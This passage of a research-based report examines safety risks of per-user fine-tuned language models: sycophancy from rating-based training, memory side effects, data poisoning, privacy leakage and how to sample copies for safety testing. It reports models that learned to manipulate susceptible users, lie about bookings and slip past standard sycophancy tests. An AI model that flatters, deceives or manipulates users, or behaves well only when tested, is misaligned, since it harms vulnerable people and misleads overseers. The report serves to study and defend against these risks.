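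Common precautions did not solve the problem. General safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, but they improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. In the booking experiment, another model filtered out harmful conversations before training. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

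These effects all occurred in one shared model. Williams and colleagues expect separate adapters for each user to make them worse, but did not test this. Part of the case for this is strong, because the shared model had to keep behaving well with 98 percent of users to keep their approval, whereas a susceptible person's own copy would train on that person's approval alone. That copy wouldn't need a cue that the user was susceptible before behaving harmfully, so a test on the right subject could reveal the behavior more easily than in the shared model. But the provider would have to test that particular copy, because the base model and all the other copies could behave well.

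In other ways, separate copies could be less harmful. The shared model learned from all susceptible users, in a setting with 76,800 generated opening situations. One person gives far fewer ratings, and that person's copy would have to produce the rewarded behavior by chance before training could reinforce it. Copies belonging to users who don't reward manipulation would also never train on ratings from users who do. Separate copies would probably harm fewer people but remove a restraint on how severe the harm could get for them.

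### The GPT-4o update

A similar reward signal contributed to a real failure in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

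OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. After two days of monitoring, the company changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

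Recovery would be harder with personal copies. OpenAI could watch one model's behavior across all its users and replace it for everyone at once. Personal copies could become sycophantic at different times and to different degrees, so a provider would have to find the affected copies and choose a safe earlier revision for each. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't help identify them, because the owner of a sycophantic copy may be very satisfied with it. However, a mistake in one person's copy would not reach every user within a day, as OpenAI's did.

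OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed more personalization features among its remedies, to give users more control over ChatGPT's behavior. Such features differ from personalization through ratings, because a user who selects a warmer tone knows what they asked for, while someone who rates answers may never realize that they are training a model to agree with them.

### Sycophancy measured under personalization

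Most measurements of sycophancy since then concern details about the user in the prompt. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked five models about personal conflicts in which the person asking was at fault, and counted the answers that suggested no wrongdoing. Adding a memory profile raised the share of such answers by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with full conversations in the prompt, but not with profiles.

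Bhattacharjee and colleagues found smaller effects when they tested 14 models with invented users. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question.

The form of the memory also affects how sycophantic a model is. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models that received extracted memories were on average 2.4 times as sycophantic on science questions as models that received the original chat history, and 1.6 times as sycophantic on moral ones. With summaries of the chats, the rate was about half that with extracted memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory made answers more deferential for users with very different backgrounds, and *When Personalization Legitimizes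 Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories made most kinds of harmful request more likely to succeed. Keeping personal details out of the weights therefore doesn't prevent these problems, but it does let a provider remove a memory from the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

There is less evidence from models whose weights were changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose instructions favored a value such as supportiveness or empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent across 20 such values, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favored the opposite. For supportiveness alone, the difference was 6 points. The researchers had picked these values as likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Still, a user who asks for a supportive assistant could get a somewhat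 more sycophantic one if an automated judge scores its responses for supportiveness during training.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment with real users, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was unchanged, the second had personal details in its prompt, and the third was trained on everybody's ratings with DPO. The fourth was also trained on everybody's ratings, but with ten learned vectors for each user, placed in front of the prompt. This version comes closest to a personal copy, though all users shared its changed weights.

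People chose the first answer from the version with personal vectors as the best 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled version's 28.5 percent, the unchanged model's 22.0 percent and the prompted version's 17.7 percent. The prompted version gave shorter answers, which explains much of why people chose it less often. On a ten-point scale, the two fine-tuned versions scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. Users gave higher ratings for both traits. With length and the other measured traits held equal, each extra point of sycophancy added 2.25 points to a conversation's rating out of 100.

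The main sycophancy results combine the two fine-tuned versions, so they don't show whether the personal vectors made the model more sycophantic. The vectors added only 1.5 points to the average rating, which suggests they changed the model's behavior much less than the pooled training did. As with Dong and colleagues' reward models, much of the damage may come from preference training itself. The experiment didn't include a full adapter trained on one person's ratings, which could change behavior more than ten vectors do.

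Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, which bears on every result here from simulated users. Given the real conversations, the simulator picked the participant's favorite version 40 percent of the time, while the participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69 percent of the time. In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to make the model's next answer more sycophantic. With simulated users, it tended to make the next answer less sycophantic, although the model's answers were more sycophantic overall. A provider that tests personal copies only with simulated users could therefore overestimate their overall sycophancy but miss how it builds up with a real person.

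## What are the side effects of writing personal facts into the weights?

A model with facts about its user trained into its weights may invent further facts about that person, follow instructions less well, or keep details the user wanted removed. Some of these problems also occur when the same facts are in the prompt, so a fair test has to compare the two methods.

### How a fact gets into the weights

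The simplest method is to train on text about the user. Magister and colleagues turned their 100 conversations into 3,726 questions with answers and trained Llama-3-8B on them. The standard training loss counts every token equally, so the model mostly learned the fixed instructions at the start of each example. It got 41 percent of the test questions right, while answering no to every question would have scored 50 percent. Counting the question and answer ten times as heavily raised accuracy to 81.5 percent. The amount of training mattered as much. One pass over each conversation gave 58 percent, and after 20 passes the model wrote incoherent sentences. Retrieving three past conversations into the prompt gave 86.5 percent.

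Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, collected the web pages that 150 people had visited, according to their Google search histories. They trained one adapter per person on Qwen3-0.6B to predict the text of those pages. Each adapter improved predictions of its own participant's pages, held out of training, more than predictions of other people's pages, so the adapters had learned something specific to each person. But on 36 general-knowledge questions that the participants had also answered, the models picked the participant's answer 32.9 percent of the time with the adapter and 33.7 percent without it. The adapters made correct answers more likely and participants' wrong answers less likely. People don't remember everything they read, so a model trained on someone's reading can correctly answer questions that the person gets wrong.

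Knowledge editing calculates a change to a few chosen weights instead. One such method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose a matrix W receives the signal k when the model reads a person's name, and the output v would lead the model to the desired fact. ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk) cᵀ / (cᵀk)

For the input k, the new matrix gives exactly v. For any other input x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times cᵀx / cᵀk. ROME sets the list of numbers c to keep this shift small for typical inputs, but the shift is rarely zero, so an edit about one person can slightly affect text about something else.

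A third method, which Profile-to-PEFT also follows, uses a second network to turn text into an adapter. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes another example, Doc-to-LoRA. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains how to train such a network. A frozen model answers a question twice, once with the text in its prompt and once with the generated adapter instead. The network learns to generate adapters that make the second answer match the first.

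Long histories are difficult for these networks. According to *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026), merging one adapter per piece of history weakens the signal to roughly 1/√N of its strength for N pieces, which would be a tenth for 100 pieces. In *DPPM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the pieces before generating a single adapter. On a benchmark of simulated users' preferences, their method answered 54.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 33.0 percent with the whole history in the prompt and 28.5 percent with no history. But their network had trained on 18,527 similar examples, an advantage the prompt-based methods apparently lacked.

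### Separating knowledge from storage

Even one sentence about the user in the prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) stated the user's identity in the prompt, using 31 identities from seven categories, including religion, age and gender. In one case, a model could solve a school mathematics problem about renovating and selling a house, but refused when the user was described as Muslim, on the grounds that flipping houses was illegal.

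The direction of the change depended on the model and the identity. GPT-3.5 responded to fewer unsafe requests when given any of the identities, but most of the identities lowered its scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Describing the user as a minor usually made models safer, while describing the user as non-binary tended to make them less safe. These models are now old, but the result matters for any test of in-weight memory, because learning its owner's identity might by itself change which requests a copy refuses.

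A provider can separate the two effects by testing the base model with the same fact in its prompt. If S is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

effect of knowing = S(base model with the fact in its prompt) − S(base model)

effect of storage = S(personal copy) − S(base model with the fact in its prompt)

Suppose the base model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, or 97 percent with the fact in its prompt, and the personal copy refuses 90 percent. Having the fact available raises refusals by 2 points, and storing it in the weights instead of the prompt lowers them by 7, so comparing only the copy with the base model would show a loss of 5. The 7-point loss also includes any damage that fine-tuning on other text would cause. To measure that damage, the provider would need to train another copy on a similar amount of text about something else. The comparison also works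 only if the personal copy has learned the fact.

### Invented memories and ignored instructions

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared the two routes directly on accuracy and style, but not on refusals. A language model generated 50 fictional users and their conversation histories. For each user, Deng trained one adapter on Qwen3-4B and built a retrieval system that put five relevant passages in the prompt. Some test questions were about facts in the history, while others, such as whether the user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy, were about things that had never come up.

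| Method | Questions about stated facts answered correctly | Questions about unstated facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to say when something had not come up | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with the same instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |

Without the instruction, the adapters usually made up an answer when there was nothing to remember. The instruction helped, but left them 46 percentage points behind retrieval. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 79 points. However, retrieval tended to answer that something hadn't come up even when it had, and it missed almost two thirds of the facts that users had stated. The size of the adapters' advantage in recall is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives their score as 56.3 percent instead of 73.7.

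Better training data can reduce invented memories. Magister and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of questions about topics that had and hadn't come up in conversation. Their best model correctly answered no to 92 percent of the questions about undiscussed topics, compared with 89 percent for the best retrieval system. The model was worse at confirming real conversations, answering 71 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the retrieval system.

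Other false answers seem to come from the model's knowledge of the user, regardless of where it is stored, so moving the user's history from the weights to the prompt wouldn't necessarily prevent them. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that models with access to a user's history sometimes answer general factual questions according to what the user said earlier instead of what is true.

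Training can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Deng trained adapters on real users' product reviews, making 20 passes over about five examples per person. The adapters predicted the right star rating 31.5 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the most common rating would have scored 59.5 percent. The prompt specified a whole number, but about a fifth of the outputs were something else, many of them fractions such as "4/5".

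Deng's claim that format explains the whole loss is doubtful. It rests on accuracy rising to 100 percent when only the digits 1 to 5 were allowed, but reading the malformed answers generously raised accuracy only to 34.2 percent. A perfect score is also hard to believe, because the best method in the earlier comparison on Llama-2-7B still missed by 0.152 stars on average. The experiment does show that heavy training on a few records can make a copy fail to follow a simple instruction.

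Wigbels and colleagues' adapters had a similar problem. In a control test with four options per question, they did no better than chance at choosing the letter of the right answer. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the adapters picked the right one 70 to 72 percent of the time, so they had learned the information but couldn't produce it in the requested form. The researchers expected this, because training a model to predict the text of web pages doesn't teach it to follow instructions.

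More careful methods do less damage. The copies of Magister and colleagues, which learned from questions and answers, lost less than two points on each of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, have the model write questions for which a new text would be useful and answer them with the text in its prompt. They then train added weights until the model gives similar answers without the text, mixing in general questions with the original model's own answers to preserve its other behavior. To measure how much the model learned, they also use the prompt as a control:

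recovered gain = (updated model's score − original model's score) / (original model's score with the text − original model's score)

After 50 successive factual edits to a model with 14 billion weights, the recovered gain was 88.9 percent, and the model kept 99.8 percent of its performance on other questions. With AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method, the figures were 22.7 percent and 96.0 percent. Side effects this small would be acceptable for most purposes, but an average score can stay high while a rare behavior changes, such as refusing a particular kind of dangerous request. The test also used factual edits rather than a record of someone's life.

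### Facts in the wrong place and changed refusals

Editing a fact in a model can affect its answers to unrelated questions. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used ROME to change ten facts about the world in Llama-3-8B. They gave the original and edited models the same prompts, and a language model suggested how the two models' answers differed. Another language model then tested whether each suggestion helped tell the models' new answers apart.

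The edited model often drifted to politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits was about Albania's capital, Tirana. The differences were moderate. Given one answer from each model, a confirmed suggestion could be used to tell which was which in 63 to 71 percent of pairs on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A standard questionnaire that compared only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change, so an auditor would have to read longer answers to notice the drift.

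If personal facts spread in the same way, a user's illness could appear in a letter to their employer. A model with the illness in its prompt might make the same mistake, but the provider could then leave the illness out of the prompt when the user writes to their employer. An adapter is active on every prompt unless the provider switches off the whole adapter.

Pope and colleagues also found that the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. This is weak evidence about refusals, because they appear to have edited the version of Llama-3-8B without safety training. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from edits to Llama-2 and an early Mistral model. It cites earlier evidence that editing increases harmful responses. In its own tests, editing one layer widened the gap between the rates of harmful answers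 in pseudocode and in ordinary text. The larger Llama model was generally less affected. Both model families are old, and the edits did not add facts about a user.

Edits can also make a model look safer than it is. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that edits meant to stop toxic output in many cases lowered the toxicity score because the model produced degenerate text, not because it had learned to avoid unsafe content. A provider testing a personal copy should therefore check that the copy still answers ordinary questions sensibly before treating a drop in harmful answers as an improvement.

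### What an adapter can reveal

An adapter has ample room for private information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. They counted the memorized bits of a sequence x as

m(x) = max(0, log₂ [ p(x) / Q(x) ])

Here Q(x) is the probability of x under the random process that produced it, and p(x) is the probability the trained model assigns to x. LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, the phone adapter with 17.4 million parameters could hold about 4 to 7 megabytes. This estimate is rough because the measurements come from much smaller adapters, and ordinary training fills only part of the capacity.

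The researchers also hid random numbers in the answers of a training set for an ordinary task. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce given answers, stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. An eight-digit number contains 26.6 bits. If the model stored 60 percent of the bits in every such secret, someone with access to its probabilities would have to search about 1,600 likely numbers instead of 100 million. A form of reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because the model rarely or never produced them by chance and so was never rewarded for them. Most in-weight memory methods use supervised training, so they carry the higher risk.

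*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) is more reassuring about longer passages. In tests with GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, LoRA led to much less memorization than full fine-tuning, and the models reproduced almost none of their training text closely enough to count as plagiarism. But a user's fine-tuned model can reveal their diagnosis without quoting the medical letter that mentioned it.

The danger depends on who can use the personalized model. Some of Personal AI's customers let clients talk to their models. If the facts were in the prompt, a provider could include the owner's private notes only when the owner is asking. When they are in the weights, clients talk to the same adapter that learned the private details, and the provider has to rely on the model not to reveal them. The provider could switch the adapter off for clients, but they would then get the base model.

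The adapter may also identify its owner. In the study by Wigbels and colleagues, adapters gave higher probability to their own participants' unseen pages, by an average of 0.107 nats per token, or about 11 percent. This small advantage adds up over a long text, so someone who obtained an unnamed adapter and a sample of a suspected owner's reading could test whether the two match. The study did not measure how often such a test would be correct.

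### Planted facts and incomplete deletion

An assistant that trains on its user's email or browsing also trains on what strangers write. Suppose a message falsely claims that the user has changed banks, and the system turns it into a training question. If the claim were stored in a notes file, the user could find and delete it, but they can't do that with the weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, notes that the weight-update methods it covers have no audit trail showing where a change came from and no way to detect poisoned updates. If the provider discards conversations after training, as the method of Magister and colleagues allows, the source is even harder to find.

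Whether a planted claim fades depends on the design of the memory. Chen and colleagues show that when a system keeps updating a memory, an early session's influence can shrink by a constant factor with each later session. If the factor is 0.9, about 4 percent is left after 30 more sessions. Their own method adds a direct path from every session to the final adapter so that early facts survive. This helps a copy retain a fact the user mentioned only once, such as an allergy, but it could preserve a planted claim just as well. A second path processes the sessions in order and can revise old information, but this helps against a planted claim only if a later session contradicts it.

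Even a fact that the provider knows about is hard to delete on its own, because the same weights also store other information. Deleting the whole adapter removes everything that training added, because the base model never changed. To remove one fact and keep the rest, the provider can go back to a revision from before the adapter was trained on that fact and repeat the later training without it. This requires the other training records, so a provider that discarded them to protect privacy can't do it. The provider would also have to delete the generated questions about the fact and every old revision trained on it.

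Systems that generate adapters from a stored history make deletion easier. The provider removes the unwanted session from the history and generates a new adapter without it, which takes less than a second with Profile-to-PEFT. However, the provider has to keep the rest of the history, and traces of the session could remain in the generating network if the provider also used the session to train it.

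Gradual fading is less thorough. Under Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's decay rule, exp(−Δt/τ), 37 percent of a change remains after τ days and 5 percent after 3τ. Fading also weakens anything else that uses the same columns of the adapter's matrix.

Training a model to forget has side effects too. Pope and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When completing text about unrelated people and things, the model left blanks, gave generic answers or made factual mistakes slightly more often. They found no confirmed change in its responses to prompts about personality and values.

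Asking the copy about a deleted fact is a weak test, because a model can learn to output "I don't know" while the fact still influences its probabilities. A stricter test would compare the probability the copy assigns to the deleted text with the probability assigned by a copy that was never trained on it. Tan and colleagues' measure could express any difference in bits, but the tester would need the deleted text.

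## How many personal copies must be tested to know that the rest are safe?

A provider that tests 30,000 randomly chosen personal copies and finds no bad ones can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one copy in 10,000 is bad. If it runs a million copies, up to 100 bad ones could remain. If only one of the million were bad, the provider would have to test 950,000 copies to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. The companies described earlier have published no such tests, so the evidence comes from calculation and laboratory models.

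### The cost of testing every copy

The 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study of fine-tuning have become a common safety test. They cover 11 categories, including malware, fraud and privacy violations, with 30 requests in each. A provider with one shared model needs 330 answers to run the test once. With a million personal copies, it needs

1,000,000 × 330 = 330 million answers

for one revision of each copy. If every copy trains nightly, that comes to about 120 billion answers a year.

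In the fastest run measured for *MinT*, one engine with four GPUs completed 5.75 requests per second. At that rate, testing the whole fleet within a day would take roughly 660 engines, or some 2,700 GPUs, in addition to those needed to serve users. Answers in that run were also limited to 64 tokens, whereas *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 500 in its safety test and used a second model with eight billion weights to judge each answer. It compared only 235 fine-tuned models, yet it used the 330 requests partly because a larger test would have taken too much computation.

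A more thorough test soon becomes impractical for a fleet. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han, 2026) used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks to audit 14 fine-tuned models. The same audit of a million copies would take 12.5 billion answers per revision. The 330 million answers needed to give every personal copy one small test would be enough to run Han's full set on a shared model more than 26,000 times.

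Some providers test every model that developers and businesses fine-tune on their services. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a check that blocks a model from deployment if too many of its answers fail in any category of harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check that simulates a conversation with each new model. Neither document gives the number of prompts, and neither service was built for a million nightly updates. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users.

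Microsoft stores only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This limits what the company keeps about its customers, but an auditor who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell a model that barely passed from one that passed easily.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the fleet is bad, meaning that these copies would fail whatever test the provider has chosen. The chance that n randomly chosen copies all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would still turn up 5 percent of the time:

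(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Copies tested, none bad | Upper bound on the share of bad copies | Bad copies still possible in a million | Answers at 330 per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.2% | 11,600 | 84,480 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 330,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 990,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 million |

The size of the fleet hardly affects the percentage as long as the sample is a small part of it, which makes sampling practical. Twenty engines running at MinT's fastest rate could test 30,000 copies in a day.

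According to *MinT*, Mind Lab checked 256 adapters, including at least one from each of the 100 blocks of 10,000 in its catalog. It opened each file and read some of the numbers in it, which took 145 seconds in total, and all 256 passed. This is decent evidence that most of the catalog is readable, and the check would probably have exposed a block that was corrupted throughout. But the check didn't run the adapters, so it provides no evidence about safety. Even if all 256 had passed a safety test, up to about 11,600 unsafe copies could have remained in the catalog.

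Finding one bad copy in a sample of 30,000 raises the upper bound on the share of bad copies from about 3/n to 4.7/n, or 158 copies in a million. The provider can repair the copy it found, but it doesn't know which other users have bad copies.

The bound also assumes that the test detects every bad copy. If it detects a bad copy with probability s, the bound becomes roughly 3/(s × n). If the test misses half of them, there could still be up to 200 bad copies after 30,000 clean results. For some failures, s may be close to zero. The manipulative model trained by Williams and colleagues passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so running those tests on more copies wouldn't have helped.

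The same arithmetic applies to the prompts. A copy that refuses all 30 requests in one category could still answer up to about 10 percent of similar requests. When Fraser and colleagues ran a 440-request test five times on the same models, the scores varied between runs, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the base models. A copy close to the pass mark could therefore fail one run and pass the next without any change to its weights.

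When copies are retrained every night, a provider that tests 256 of them a night will have tested about 30,000 revisions after 117 nights. If all of them pass, the 0.01 percent bound applies to the average over those 117 nights, not to last night's revisions, of which the provider has tested only 256. If a faulty update had damaged 1 percent of the copies last night, the sample would have had about an 8 percent chance of missing them all.

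### Why a low average can hide bad copies

Imagine an even fleet, in which every copy answers 2 percent of harmful requests, and an uneven fleet, in which 99 percent of copies answer 1 percent of them and the remaining copies answer them all. The average for the uneven fleet is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.99%

which is almost the same as for the even fleet. But in a fleet of a million, 10,000 people would have a copy that never refuses.

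Whether the provider notices the copies that answer everything depends on how it divides its test requests. Suppose it can collect 100,000 answers. If it sends one request to each of 100,000 copies, it will get about 2,000 harmful answers from the even fleet and 1,990 from the uneven one, so it can't tell them apart. If it sends all 330 requests to each of 303 copies, it has a 95 percent chance of including at least one copy that answers everything. If it sends five requests to each of 20,000 copies, it should find about 200 such copies, which it can recognize because a healthy copy would almost never answer all five.

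A complete loss of refusals therefore takes little computation to detect. Sending five harmful requests to every copy in the fleet would produce 5 million answers, which would take one engine about ten days. Partial losses, such as those Cao and colleagues found after training on general instructions, are harder to detect. A copy that answers half of all harmful requests would answer all five only 3 percent of the time. Flagging copies that answer at least three of the five would catch half of such copies, but it would usually miss a copy that is dangerous on only one subject.

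In experiments by Taraghi and colleagues, the average change in safety hid large differences between models. They fine-tuned four chat models on public datasets using four methods. Across the 235 models they analyzed, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The standard deviation of the change was 3.1 points for IA³, a method that rescales a model's internal signals, and 10.9 points for P-Tuning, which learns extra vectors for the input. Safety changed significantly in five of the 11 categories, improving for malware and worsening for child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy violations.

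Before calculating these results, the researchers removed 10 models that failed to run properly and 19 whose general ability had dropped sharply. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a provider can't exclude its broken copies, because each one has a user. It should report how many copies fall below a set standard in each category, along with the average.

### Testing the riskiest copies first

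A provider can find more unsafe copies with the same effort by grouping them by training method, amount of data, number of updates or kind of data, and testing more copies from the riskier groups. Earlier experiments give some guidance on which groups those are. Training on general instructions did more damage than training on school mathematics in most of Cao and colleagues' models, and Taraghi and colleagues found that LoRA and IA³ were generally safer than methods that learn vectors for the input.

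Suppose a fleet of a million copies contains 100 bad ones, and 90 of them are among the 10,000 copies trained on long chat histories. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole fleet has a 26 percent chance of including a bad copy. If the provider instead samples 1,500 of those 10,000 copies and 1,500 of the rest, it should find 13 or 14 bad copies.

The same choice makes things worse if the provider has misjudged where the risk lies. If testing 1,500 of the other 990,000 copies finds no bad ones, up to about 1,980 of those 990,000 could still be bad. If a random sample of 3,000 from the whole fleet had contained no bad copies, the limit for the whole fleet would have been about 1,000.

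A provider can easily misjudge the risk. It would need to study private conversations to identify people like the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and privacy law may limit how it chooses users to test. Grouping users also cannot predict the part of the risk that comes from the random seed. In one experiment by Fraser and colleagues, two versions of a small Llama model that differed only in their seed complied with 73 and 82 percent of harmful requests.

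Weight screening, which judges an adapter from its weights without running the model, might identify suspicious copies with less computation. However a provider chooses high-risk copies, it should also test a random sample of the whole fleet, because the 3/n bound from that sample holds even if the provider has misjudged the risks.

### How much the copies have in common

Testing a million personal copies of one model is less difficult than testing a million unrelated models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models from 75 pretraining runs and gave safety training to two copies of each, with the training examples in a different order for each copy. They measured how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful requests. The failure rates on individual requests had a correlation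 of 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data.

A weakness in the base model is therefore a good guide to where its copies will fail. If a provider finds a dangerous request that one copy answers, it can try that request on the others before paying for a general test. The result is less useful for predicting how often a copy will fail. The order of the training examples alone accounted for 19 percent of the variation in the models' overall failure rates, and personal copies also differ in what they learned from their users.

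The differences between copies may also follow a pattern, like the 32 shared directions that Sui and colleagues found in personal adapters. A provider could test copies that lie unusually far along such directions instead of choosing copies at random. This would work only if those directions also captured the changes that affect safety, which the researchers didn't examine. Some evidence suggests that a shared base helps with repairs. Han derived a single safety patch from each base model and applied it to several fine-tuned versions. For the small Qwen models, the patch recovered about 36 percent of the average score lost in fine-tuning.

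### When one shared model fails

A shared model is easier to test, but any fault the tests miss reaches every user. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Suppose training has a 1 percent chance of producing a bad model. If a million people share one model, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody has a bad one and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. If each person has an independently trained copy, about 10,000 people will almost certainly have a bad one. The expected number of people affected is the same in both cases, but separate copies make it much less likely that everyone is affected and nearly certain that some people are. Real personal copies fall between these two cases because they inherit the base model's faults and add their own.

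Researchers study the risks of such sharing under the name algorithmic monoculture, which means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, for example to screen job applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one employer. The result depends on the decisions affecting each other, as when employers compete for the same applicants, so it applies only loosely to personal assistants.

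The measure in Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, is more useful for a fleet. It divides how often all systems fail the same person by how often that would happen if their failures were independent:

H = P(all systems fail) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

The same formula works with prompts in place of people. If two copies each fail on 2 percent of prompts independently, both fail on 0.04 percent. If they fail on the same prompts, both fail on 2 percent, and H is 50. A high H helps someone looking for an attack that works on every copy. It also helps an auditor, because the failures of one copy then reveal those of the others.

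Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee a high H. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but their results for shared base models were mixed. Training only a simple classifier on top of a frozen model led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the model itself. Copies with very small adapters may likewise share more of their failures than copies with large ones, though the study's experiments used older image and text classifiers.

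Separate models don't fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improving individual models mostly did not reduce shared failures. If a provider uses one personal copy to judge another's answers, both may therefore make the same mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a similar warning about groups of AI agents built on one base model.

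However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that measured monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, which is one reason even the separately pretrained models of Chang and colleagues had a correlation of 0.811. A provider that finds its copies failing on the same prompts should therefore run those prompts on the base model too. If the base model also fails, repairing it and retraining the adapters could help all the copies. If it doesn't, the fault probably comes from personalization, and the provider has to find out how many other copies have it.

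## Can unsafe copies be found from their weights or their answers?

Automated checks can find faulty copies when the provider knows what fault to look for and has labeled examples made by the same training method. They become much less reliable when either is missing. All the evidence comes from adapters and models that researchers built or downloaded from public collections, and none from copies trained on individual users' records.

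### Reading an adapter without running it

Weight screening starts from the product BA, because A and B mean little separately. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the copy's behavior unchanged. The screening program splits BA into a sum of simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part responds to one pattern, v, in the input and adds one direction, u, to the output. The singular values σ₁ to σᵣ give the strength of each part, from strongest to weakest. They are unrelated to the function σ in the DPO formula. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 parts per matrix, and a program can compute their strengths from a 16 by 16 matrix without computing the full 4096 by 4096 product. A classifier trained on adapters of known kind then learns which strengths or directions go with each kind of training.

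Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, explain why the strongest part is so informative. Suppose an adapter for an image generator has learned a single subject. When a cue a appears in the input, the adapter adds a direction w to the output:

BAx = γ(aᵀx)w

Here γ is the adapter's strength. The leading direction u₁ then matches w exactly. Changing the trigger word changes a, and rescaling the adapter changes γ, but w must stay the same for the adapter to keep working.

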